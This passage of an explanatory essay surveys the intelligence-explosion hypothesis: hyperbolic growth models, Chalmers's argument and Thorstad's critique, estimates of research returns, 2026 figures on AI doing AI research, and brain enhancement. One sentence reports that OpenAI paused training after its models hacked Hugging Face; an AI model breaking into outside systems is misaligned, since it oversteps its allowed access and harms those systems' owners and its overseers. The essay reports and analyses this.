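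Musk's predicted dates warrant some skepticism. Electrek (2026) reports that in 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence by 2025, and then moved the date to 2026.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, ended a product presentation in May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He afterwards told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he understands the term as "the era that we're in". The two remarks don't quite agree, because "foothills" suggests that the singularity is still ahead. At Stanford a month later, he described an enormous but finite change, saying that artificial general intelligence could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

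According to *Have we reached the AI singularity?* in The Week, the scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of these executives had defined the term. This is a little unfair to Hassabis, who did say what he meant, but his meaning is so broad that it is hard to see what could prove him wrong. If the singularity is an era of fast progress in AI, it has begun, but that doesn't mean AI is improving itself in the way Good described.

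### When does growth become infinite?

Many of the growth models in this field are relatives of one equation, which Sandberg gives as:

X′ = gX^φ

X is the quantity that grows, such as knowledge, and X′ is how much it grows per year. The constant g sets the overall pace. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps people produce more. If φ is 1, twice as much knowledge yields twice as many new discoveries per year. If φ is greater than 1, it yields more than twice as many, which is called increasing returns. If φ is less than 1, it yields fewer than twice as many.

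Suppose that X starts at 1 and g is 0.02. Then X grows at 2 percent a year to begin with, whatever the value of φ, but the paths soon separate:

| φ | X after t years | After 50 years | After 90 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/100)² | 2.25 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1 | e^(t/50) | 2.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/100)² | 4 | 100 | infinite |

The middle row is exponential growth, in which X doubles about every 35 years forever. X eventually exceeds any given number, but it is finite on every date. The bottom row is often called hyperbolic growth. The first doubling takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15. Each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a hundred years.

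The speed explosion follows the same arithmetic. Chalmers quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 version, in which computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the designers experience time. Once the designers are computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes six months, so the infinite series is over in four years. Chalmers adds that if each generation were also 10 percent more intelligent, intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years.

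Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil doubted that φ could be greater than 1 and thought infinite information too unlikely to accept. He preferred a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. In one of Sandberg's examples, X rises from 1 to about 5.6, then to 595 and then to 194 million over three equal periods, and remains finite at every later date.

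The date of an infinity depends heavily on φ. With the same starting point, changing φ from 1.5 to 1.1 moves the infinity from year 100 to year 500, and changing it to 1.01 moves it to year 5,000. Nobody can measure φ for human knowledge nearly that accurately, so a model of this kind may be right about the general shape of growth and still be useless for predicting when a singularity would happen.

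### Why an infinity marks the end of a model

Real quantities do not become infinite. When an equation gives an infinite answer, it has left out something that matters by that point. Sandberg compares growth models with Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which physicists still use despite their singularities.

Sandberg describes a paper by Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who require that knowledge never become infinite in the future and that it was never zero in the past. Any φ above 1 fails the first condition and any φ below 1 fails the second, which leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg objects that nobody should expect such a simple model to hold for all time. A hyperbola might fit this century well and fail in the next.

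The bottom row of the table shows how little the infinity may matter. In this case, φ stays at 1.5 for ninety years, by which time X has reached 100 and is growing at 20 percent a year. Then some bottleneck, perhaps a shortage of energy, lowers φ to 1, and growth continues at a steady 20 percent a year. In year 100, X is still finite, but at about 739 it is a hundred times as large as in the purely exponential case.

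Physical limits count against indefinite exponential growth as much as against hyperbolic growth. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space that a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and any exponential eventually overtakes a cube. Physics also limits how much information a system can hold, but that limit is very high. Sandberg puts it at roughly 10^43 bits for a system of one kilogram and one metre.

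Physics does rule out the last part of the curve. In the speed explosion, the thirty-first generation of processors would have about 0.06 seconds to design and build its successor. Long before that, the time needed to make a chip would limit progress more than the time needed to design it.

### Kremer's people and Solomonoff's machines

So far φ has been a number with no explanation behind it. Two models give reasons why growth might actually be hyperbolic. In the first, people do the inventing, and in the second, machines do.

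The economist Michael Kremer's model, as Sandberg presents it, is about population. Kremer assumes that output per person stays at subsistence level, so that when people invent a better way of producing food, the result is more people and not richer people. He also assumes that technology (A) grows in proportion both to the population (L) and to existing technology, or A′ = BLA, where B is a constant. More people means more inventors, and inventors build on earlier inventions. Since the population can grow only as far as technology allows, the two assumptions combine into:

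L′ = kL²

Here k is another constant and φ is 2, so the growth rate is proportional to the number of people. If a population of 100 million grows at 0.1 percent a year, a population of a billion will grow at 1 percent. The time left until the population becomes infinite is one divided by the current growth rate, which is a thousand years in the first case and a hundred in the second. Kremer compared this with historical estimates and found that population growth rates had been roughly proportional to population.

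The loop broke when higher output stopped leading to more people. In rich countries, families used their higher incomes to live better and had fewer children. Alexander (2019) calls this the cancellation of a singularity and suggests that AI could revive it, because AI may let people turn money directly into researchers.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already worked out a loop of that kind. Ray Solomonoff, one of the pioneers of AI, imagined a time when machines could do computer science about as well as people. He called the size of the computer science community c, counting both people and machines, and set it to 1 at the start. The amount of computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is the rate of spending on machine researchers. The model has two equations:

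c′ = Rx

(ln x)′ = Ac

According to the first, the community grows by however many machine researchers the money buys. According to the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose A so that a community of size 1 would double x every four years, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Together the equations give:

c′ = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

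Once c is large, the c² term dominates, and the model behaves like Kremer's. Solomonoff printed the time to infinity for three levels of spending, and Sandberg repeats his figures, but they are slightly wrong. An exact solution of the equation gives earlier dates:

| R | Printed time (years) | Exact time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

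For the two larger values of R, the exact time is (2/Ak) × arctan k, where this k is the square root of 2R/A − 1. The error is only about a tenth of a year and doesn't affect the argument. Cutting the spending to a hundredth delays the infinity by less than 17 years, because even a fixed community keeps making computing cheaper, so a small budget eventually buys a great many machines.

Solomonoff attached a date to the middle row. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost 100 billion dollars. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about 100 million dollars by 2025, when the model starts. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on gives an R of 0.1, which puts the infinity in about 2036.

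He did not believe the infinite result. He wrote that such results usually indicate a breakdown of the equations, and he regarded the continued fall in computing costs as the critical assumption. He predicted that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. He thought this might deliver a century's worth of advances, comparable to relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers, in a single year.

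Even that prediction relies on the steepest part of the curve. By his equation, the community reaches ten times its original size after a little less than ten years, and a hundred times about a year later, six weeks before its size becomes infinite. By then the price of computing would be halving every two weeks, which is hard to believe of manufactured goods. The tenfold increase is much easier to defend, because it requires prices to halve about every five months, and only at the end of the decade.

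Neither model contains a variable for intelligence. Solomonoff's equations describe growth in the number of researchers of roughly human ability, which Chalmers calls a "population explosion". Solomonoff added in an afterthought that one large machine would probably get more done than many separate ones with the same total power, because its parts could share all their information, but he did not include this in the equations. Sandberg found a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur. He thought building one might be the hardest problem in the field, because it would need some way to bound the abilities of superhuman minds.

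### Does history follow any of these curves?

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in *Science* the most famous attempt to fit a hyperbola to history, an equation according to which the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. International Business Times UK's *Another Doomsday?* recounts that they based it on 24 estimates of world population over some two thousand years. Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in the infinity, and the date would also have been his 115th birthday, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. The date has just arrived, and researchers marked it with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, which Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* describes.

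The forecast did better than its reputation suggests. Sandberg writes that population has not fitted the hyperbola since 1970, but International Business Times UK reports that the equation beat many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the real population fell behind it only from about 1993. Both can be right, because the comparison can use either growth rates or totals. The hyperbola's annual growth rate is roughly one divided by the number of years left, which is 1.5 percent in 1960 and 3 percent in 1993. The real growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen notes in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster*. It was then higher than the hyperbola's rate, so the population moved ahead of the curve, which did not catch up until the 1990s.

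Newer work fits the hyperbola to a shorter period. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko reanalyzed data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 CE. He found that population at first grew exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 every 3,000 years, and that growth then gradually sped up, becoming hyperbolic only around 1700. Extending that hyperbola gives a singularity in 2030. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Austrian news agency APA, as carried by Tiroler Tageszeitung, that the fit is extraordinarily good from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century.

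This doesn't fit Kremer's model, in which the growth rate should have risen along with the population in every period. Estimates for the early millennia are rough, so the mismatch may not refute the model. But it supports the economist Javier Birchenall's argument that von Foerster mistook a temporary demographic pattern for a timeless law.

Robin Hanson, another economist, fitted the history of world output with exponentials instead of a hyperbola. In Sandberg's summary, the last two million years look like three periods of exponential growth: hunting, when the economy doubled every 224,000 years; farming, when it doubled every 909 years; and industry, when it doubled every 6.3 years. Each transition was fast compared with the doubling time before it. Hanson suggested that another might come this century.

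If the next jump were as large as the last two, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Almost anyone would call that a singularity, but it would still be plain exponential growth. However, the forecast rests on only two earlier transitions, which is very little evidence for the size of a third.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, reached the opposite conclusion about where history is going. He collected turning points in evolution and human history from various sources and estimated how much complexity each had added, assuming that bigger steps are followed by shorter gaps. Sandberg reports that the best fit was a logistic curve, X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is the growing quantity, r sets the pace and K is a ceiling. Growth is almost exponential while X is small, is fastest when X reaches half of K, and then slows toward zero. Modis's fit placed the present at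 about the halfway point, so change would be about as fast now as it will ever be.

Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts doubles every decade. Data from the early part of a logistic curve can't settle such a disagreement. If the ceiling is 100, a quantity's percentage growth rate falls by only about a tenth as the quantity rises from 1 to 10, which would be too small a change to detect in data as rough as a list of turning points.

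The lists of milestones are also suspect. Sandberg points out that people know more about recent times, that recent events seem more dramatic, and that it is easy to pick milestones that suit a theory, consciously or not. Suppose a historian lists one great event from a thousand years ago, one from a hundred, one from ten and one from last year. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, so the series points to a singularity at the time of writing, and a historian using the same method in 1500 would have found one in 1500.

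People who already believe in a particular kind of singularity are more likely to try models that contain one. The dates in Sandberg's survey vary accordingly. One author got 2053 from five data points, and others got about 2080 from economic crises. A study of discoveries in physics put the inflexion point in 1925.

Population and output figures are less open to this kind of selection, but they are relevant only to claims about a process already under way. Sandberg thinks historical data probably cannot support or refute an intelligence explosion. For most of the period these curves cover, the designers were people with much the same brains as their ancestors, so the record contains no case of designers becoming more intelligent from one generation to the next.

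## Why would intelligence explode, and where could the argument fail?

Growth curves cannot show whether ever more intelligent designers would set off an explosion, so the case for one rests on an argument, which Chalmers has stated most carefully. He broke Good's paragraph into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### From AI to AI++

Chalmers uses "AI" for any artificial system at least as intelligent as an average person. His argument has three premises:

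1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ unless what he calls a defeater intervenes. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their existing ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. He defines it narrowly because the conclusion would be nearly empty if a defeater were anything that prevented a singularity. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so he is claiming much less than Vinge or Kurzweil.

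Chalmers supports premise 1 in two ways. First, if the brain is a machine, engineers will eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation will behave intelligently. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The philosopher John Searle has argued that even a perfect simulation of a brain might lack a mind, but this doesn't affect the argument, because Chalmers judges intelligence by behaviour alone. In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

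Premise 2 depends on the idea of an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, the usual way of making human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible: as Chalmers remarks, better sex would not make the babies geniuses. Brain emulation has the same problem, since a more faithful copy of a brain is still only as intelligent as the brain. Machine learning is different, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, so if they reach the human level, premise 2 looks fairly safe. To deny it, someone would have to suppose that human intelligence happens to lie at or near a ceiling. (Chalmers also counts brain enhancement as a possible road to AI+.)

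Good asserted premise 3 with the word "unquestionably" and gave no argument for it. Chalmers supports it with the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, the thesis implies that the machine can design one at least 10 percent better than the best that people could design, and that its successor can do the same.

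### Ten percent a generation

If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence after *n* generations is 1.1^n times the starting level, and it first exceeds a hundred times that level at the 49th generation. In Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, each gain is only half as large as the last, so 10 percent is followed by 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on. Every generation is still an improvement, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent, which is too small to count as superintelligence.

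Between these two cases, the result depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink:

| Each gain compared with the one before | Successive gains (percent) | Level that intelligence approaches |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10, 10, 10 | No limit |
| 99 percent as large | 10, 9.9, 9.8 | About 17,000 times the start |
| 95 percent as large | 10, 9.5, 9.0 | About 7 times the start |
| Half as large | 10, 5, 2.5 | About 1.21 times the start |

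Returns diminish in the second row, but intelligence still passes 100 times its starting level at the 65th generation, only 16 generations later than in the first row. A critic of premise 3 therefore has to show that returns diminish quickly. Chalmers also needs proportionality to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

These figures require a scale on which "10 percent more intelligent" means something. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, someone can almost certainly find another on which it fails. For example, a sequence of machines that score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on one test would score 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a test that reports the base-2 logarithm of those scores, so the same machines would show explosive growth on the first test and steady progress on the second. He replies that the scale has to agree reasonably well with ordinary judgements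 about intelligence, so that a hundredfold increase would amount to superintelligence. That is a fair requirement, but nobody has such a scale for minds beyond the human range.

Nothing so far determines how long a generation takes. At two years each, 49 generations would take 98 years. A speed explosion could make this much shorter. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total stays under four years, however many generations there are.

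Real generations have a minimum length. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the time to train a new leading model at about three months. If no generation could take less than that, the first four would take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years and the other 45 would take 11.25 years, for a total of 15 years. This is much slower than the pure speed explosion but well within Chalmers's "decades".

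### Doing without a measure of intelligence

Many people doubt that intelligence is a single thing, or that a concept developed for humans applies to machines. Chalmers therefore gives a second version of the argument that mentions only specific capacities, G and H. G must be self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more of it. H is a capacity people care about, and a large enough increase in G must also increase H. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of scientific reasoning.

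The derivation is short. Let G(x) be how much of the capacity system x has, and let G′(x) be the most that x can build into another system. The argument makes two assumptions:

- People can build a system with more G than they have themselves, so G′(people) is greater than G(people).
- If one system has δ times as much G as another, its G′ is at least δ times as large too.

Suppose people build the best system they can, and it has δ times as much G as they do. By the second assumption, this system can build one with at least δ times its own G, and so on. After *n* generations, G is at least δ^n times the human level. If δ is 1.1, a hundredfold increase again takes 49 generations. If G has to rise a thousandfold before H rises a hundredfold, that takes 73 generations.

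In this version, much depends on the link between G and H, because an explosion in programming ability would matter far less if it stayed within programming. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the capacity to do science would rise with design ability than that the capacity to be happy would. But he adds that good designers might be able to build happy systems without being happy themselves.

### Obstacles, and Chalmers's replies

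Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. A structural obstacle would mean that no important capacity is self-amplifying. People may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, though he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had just happened to reach that limit. More intelligent systems may be possible but people may not be intelligent enough to build the first one, although their skill at programming suggests otherwise. Self-improvement might also get stuck at a design that no small change can improve, even though much better designs exist. Chalmers replies that designers can sometimes see a better design some way off and move directly to it.

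He regards diminishing returns as the most serious structural obstacle. He replies that a 10 percent gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to many kinds of breakthroughs, and the next gain might then be well over 10 percent. In his view, a relatively small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. He also notes that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

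Correlation obstacles concern the link between G and H. Programming ability might explode without any improvement in the ability to make peace or run a laboratory. Chalmers calls this an open question, but he suspects that enough capacities are correlated to make any explosion interesting.

A manifestation obstacle is a defeater that keeps an existing capacity from being used. Disasters and shortages are examples, and Chalmers acknowledges that most feedback loops in nature eventually stop for lack of resources. He expects the foreseeable energy supply to last for many generations of AI+. But he thinks the most likely defeaters are motives. People might decide not to build such systems, or AI+ systems might decide that creating successors isn't in their interest. When he discussed this at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not prevent AI+, because doing so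 would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

Events in September 2026 fit both his suspicion and the cadets' reply. As Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, the heads of several AI companies urged a slowdown in development, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for regulation to support it. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. OpenAI had already paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face. That pause was a small defeater of the kind Chalmers described, though it was temporary and affected only one company.

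### The case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed attack on premise 3. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that growth would then stay fast while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence.

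He finds Chalmers's example of Turing very weak evidence, for two reasons. It comes from the very beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show whether the returns last. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing and could not have designed a computer. Both objections seem right. Turing's machines also designed nothing, so the example does not include even one complete turn of the loop.

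Thorstad's main positive argument is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, so that the remaining fish are the ones that are hardest to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took so much extra effort that the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this, because the easy ideas run out no matter who does the research.

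He also cites bottlenecks as a reason. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Factories, mines and power stations are slow to build, and physical limits are already making it hard to shrink transistors. This argument works best against an explosion that takes days and is much weaker against one that takes decades, because the slow steps would also have decades to finish.

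Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing produced only linear gains in performance. But the choice of scale matters here too. On the Elo scale, which rates chess players, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 to about a hundred to one. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore multiplies its odds against its older versions. Whether its progress counts as linear or exponential depends on whether one measures points or odds, though this reply does not cover weather prediction or protein folding.

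He invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. One candidate now is the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete, which the nonprofit METR estimates in terms of how long the tasks take people. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, that length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Task length isn't the same as intelligence, but it is probably closer to the ability to do research than a chess rating is.

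Some defenders reply by claiming less. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak one is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly holds that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still bring changes that matter for safety within a short time. A process that levelled off at seven times the human level, like the one in the third row of the table, would fall well short of the growth Thorstad attacks but would still be a very big event.

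### How quickly may ideas get harder to find?

Yudkowsky calls the disputed quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking power a system gets by using its thinking power to improve itself. He has argued that the returns need not be poor, because the evolution of humans from apelike ancestors brought enormous gains in ability without requiring exponentially more natural selection. This is some evidence about how hard it is to find better minds, but it doesn't show what happens once minds do the searching, because natural selection was not itself becoming more intelligent.

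Forethought frames the question as a condition that researchers can try to measure. Progress accelerates if doubling the input to research more than doubles the output. Economists use r for the number of times output doubles when input doubles once, so this means r is greater than 1. Suppose the output is better AI software, and software twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, doubling the researchers more than doubles the software's efficiency, which more than doubles the researchers again, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

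This condition changes the meaning of Thorstad's best example. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled 21 or 22 times under Moore's law, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went along with about five doublings of output, and Forethought gives roughly the same figure for computing power per dollar. So r was far above 1 even though ideas were getting much harder to find. There was no explosion because the chips were not doing the research.

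Hardware research also involved a lot of physical equipment, so r would be lower for thinking alone. For AI software, Forethought reports estimates from the research group Epoch AI that range from 0.8 to 3.5 across several fields. Forethought prefers a value of 1.2, from Davidson and Houlden, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Some of the easiest improvements in AI have already been made. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists the removal of duplicated text from training data and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. It also shows that an explosion could be gentle at first, because each extra percent of accumulated research raises the growth rate by r − 1 percent. If r is 1.2, doubling all the research done so far makes progress only about 15 percent faster.

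A September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues uses a central estimate of about 1.39. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) analyse that paper in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. In this model, the growth rate of software quality A is proportional to A^ε, where ε is about 0.39, so each doubling of quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If software starts out growing at a rate that would double its quality every 4.5 months if it stayed constant, successive doublings take about 3.9, 3.0 and 2.3 months, and the infinite series ends after 16.7 months. Chan and colleagues treat that date as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction.

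The best available numbers favour acceleration but don't rule out a slowdown, and this uncertainty matters more than the central estimate. One estimate of r has a 90 percent interval from 0.727 to 2.094. With the rest of the model unchanged, each doubling would take about 21 percent longer than the last at the lower end, and less than half as long at the upper end. AI researchers have been more doubtful about explosive growth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey whose median respondent gave it a 20 percent chance of happening within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

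All these figures assume that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. A commenter on *Rebooting the singularity* objected that copies of one AI share the same blind spots, and that science depends on disagreement between different people. One of the paper's two authors replied with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher whom a machine can duplicate. The duplicates could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring humans draws on a shrinking pool of talent. The commenter accepted this for a few copies but not for a whole company of Avas. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes an AI as flexible as Ava, and the dispute is partly about whether one will exist.

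### Software, chips and factories

So far the loop has consisted of software alone. Forethought describes three loops, which differ in what AI improves:

| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, including algorithms and training data | Months to train a new model | About 50 percent | About 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories and make the chips | About 65 percent | About 10^6 times |
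| Chip production, with robots doing the physical work | Years to build factories | About 80 percent | About 10^5 times |

Forethought expects AI to automate them in that order, because software work is entirely virtual and AI companies already have the data to automate it. The chance of acceleration rises to 75 percent if AI automates chip technology as well as software, and to 90 percent if it automates all three. If the software loop stalled, as Thorstad would expect, an explosion could still follow, but much more slowly.

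The figure for factories is high because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which makes r equal to 1, and any improvement in robot design then pushes it above 1. Scarce raw materials would lower r. Forethought calls its numbers very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict. Chalmers would count both as manifestation obstacles, the kind he considers most serious.

Forethought's estimate of how much AI software could improve is partly speculative. It supposes that training the first AI at the level of top human experts takes about 10^29 operations, whereas a person learns with about 10^24. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a 10^5-fold improvement, which we know is possible because evolution produced the brain. The remaining factor of 10^7 is a guess about how much better than a brain a learning system could be.

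### What the figures from 2026 measure

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tried to measure how far its own model, Claude, is already doing AI research. The paper made headlines for its finding that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this rating uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" means AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people, and none was at AL5.

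The share had been below 1 percent in February, according to Mint, or 1 percent in March, according to Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Such growth need not mean that intelligence is exploding, because a share cannot exceed 100 percent, and the share of work done with any successful new tool rises steeply for a while. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude took over a task and took as long as a person to do it, the index would rise while research continued at the same speed.

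Anthropic's August risk report addresses speed more directly. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast. By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code. If research is less than twice as fast, it still takes more than half as long as before, however quickly Claude writes code. Thorstad's bottlenecks would have this effect.

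One possible bottleneck is judgement about what to try next. In an Anthropic experiment described by The Next Web, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. If this improvement continues, one of the slower parts of research would speed up too.

OpenAI's September figures measure activity rather than how much AI speeds up AI development. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. OpenAI pointed out that extra computing power complicates the comparison and that people still steer the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that public benchmark scores cannot show the speedup either, even though AI systems went from reproducing about 20 percent of the published results in one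 test to solving practically all of it within fifteen months.

None of these figures is an estimate of r. They support premise 2 by showing that AI systems are clearly contributing to better AI systems and that the feedback loop is beginning to close. Premise 3 needs evidence that the improvements compound.

### Telling an explosion from a trend

In an explosion, the doublings keep getting shorter, while on a steady exponential trend they all take the same time. One shorter doubling is not enough to show an explosion, because automating part of the research gives a one-time boost even when r is below 1, after which progress slows down again. More chips can also shorten a doubling, so a test for a software explosion has to separate their effect from that of better ideas. The fall in METR's doubling time from seven months to four is consistent with an explosion. But it was already visible in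 early June, when Claude had been leading more than about 1 percent of Anthropic's research for only a few months, so AI-led research can hardly explain most of it.

Li and colleagues calculated how long an ideal observer would need to tell the two apart. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and the observer sees every one of them and knows how fast they came at the start. The observer has to decide between steady growth and an explosion with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. With r at 1.39, the answer depends on how big the individual improvements are:

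| Each improvement multiplies capability by | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left before the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The observer gets most of a year's warning if progress consists of many small steps, but the warning comes almost too late to be useful if progress comes in a few big leaps. These months are illustrations, not forecasts. The public is in a worse position than this observer because it sees model releases rather than individual ideas. Companies would narrow that gap by regularly publishing figures like Anthropic's, especially if they also reported how long each successive improvement of a given size took.

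Delays in the research process could keep capability from becoming infinite, but they wouldn't rule out the kind of growth most people would worry about. When Li and colleagues assumed that every improvement needs a fixed time before it helps with further research, capability never became infinite, however short the delay. But with a delay of three months and r at 1.39, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every six months. At that rate, a system would go from a thousand times today's capability to a million times in half a year.

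A slow explosion is the hardest to recognise, because if r is only slightly above 1, the doublings shorten so gradually that progress looks steady for years. Using an illustrative spread of values for r based on the interval above, Li and colleagues put the chance that r exceeds 1 at about 74 percent. If it does, there is a 15 percent chance that the explosion takes more than five years and a 7 percent chance that it takes more than ten. Several years of steady growth would therefore make a fast explosion less likely, but would not show that r is below 1.

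## How could enhanced human brains start or join an intelligence explosion?

The software, chip and factory loops all run through machines. But Good's reasoning needs only designers who can produce better designers, and people might become such designers by improving their own brains. Writers on the singularity give enhancement four different roles:

- It is the singularity itself, as Kurzweil defines it.
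- It is the first cause. People with better brains build superintelligent machines sooner than ordinary people would have. Bostrom took this view in 2014, in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*.
- It is a loop of its own, in which enhanced people keep finding better enhancements. In his essay on the three schools, which the research institute MIRI (2007) published on its blog, Yudkowsky bet that people with brain-computer interfaces would use their extra intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces.
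- It is a result. Machines become superintelligent first and then enhance people. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, lists human enhancement and uploading among the technologies that a superintelligence could develop quickly.

One author can hold several of these views. Bostrom expects modest enhancement to hasten the arrival of superintelligent machines, which he thinks could then make radical enhancement possible. Kurzweil predicts that people will merge with AI, but on his timetable AI overtakes people first, so the merger is partly a result of AI's progress. For Vinge, a person becoming superhuman through a computer interface would itself be the singularity, even if no superhuman machine followed.

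The roles also require very different things of the technology. As a first cause, enhancement has to work only once, while a loop needs dozens of successful rounds, each building on the last. If enhancement is a result of the explosion, human researchers don't have to discover how to do it, but it depends on the machines' help.

### Vinge's case for amplifying people

Vinge called enhancing human intelligence "intelligence amplification", or IA. He thought it was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". Enhancement starts with a mind that can already see, speak and plan, whereas engineers building a mind from nothing would first have to work out what people really are and then reproduce all of it in a machine.

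Vinge thought biology offered at least a conjectural precedent. Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals. The biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that partnerships between organisms are a major force in evolution.

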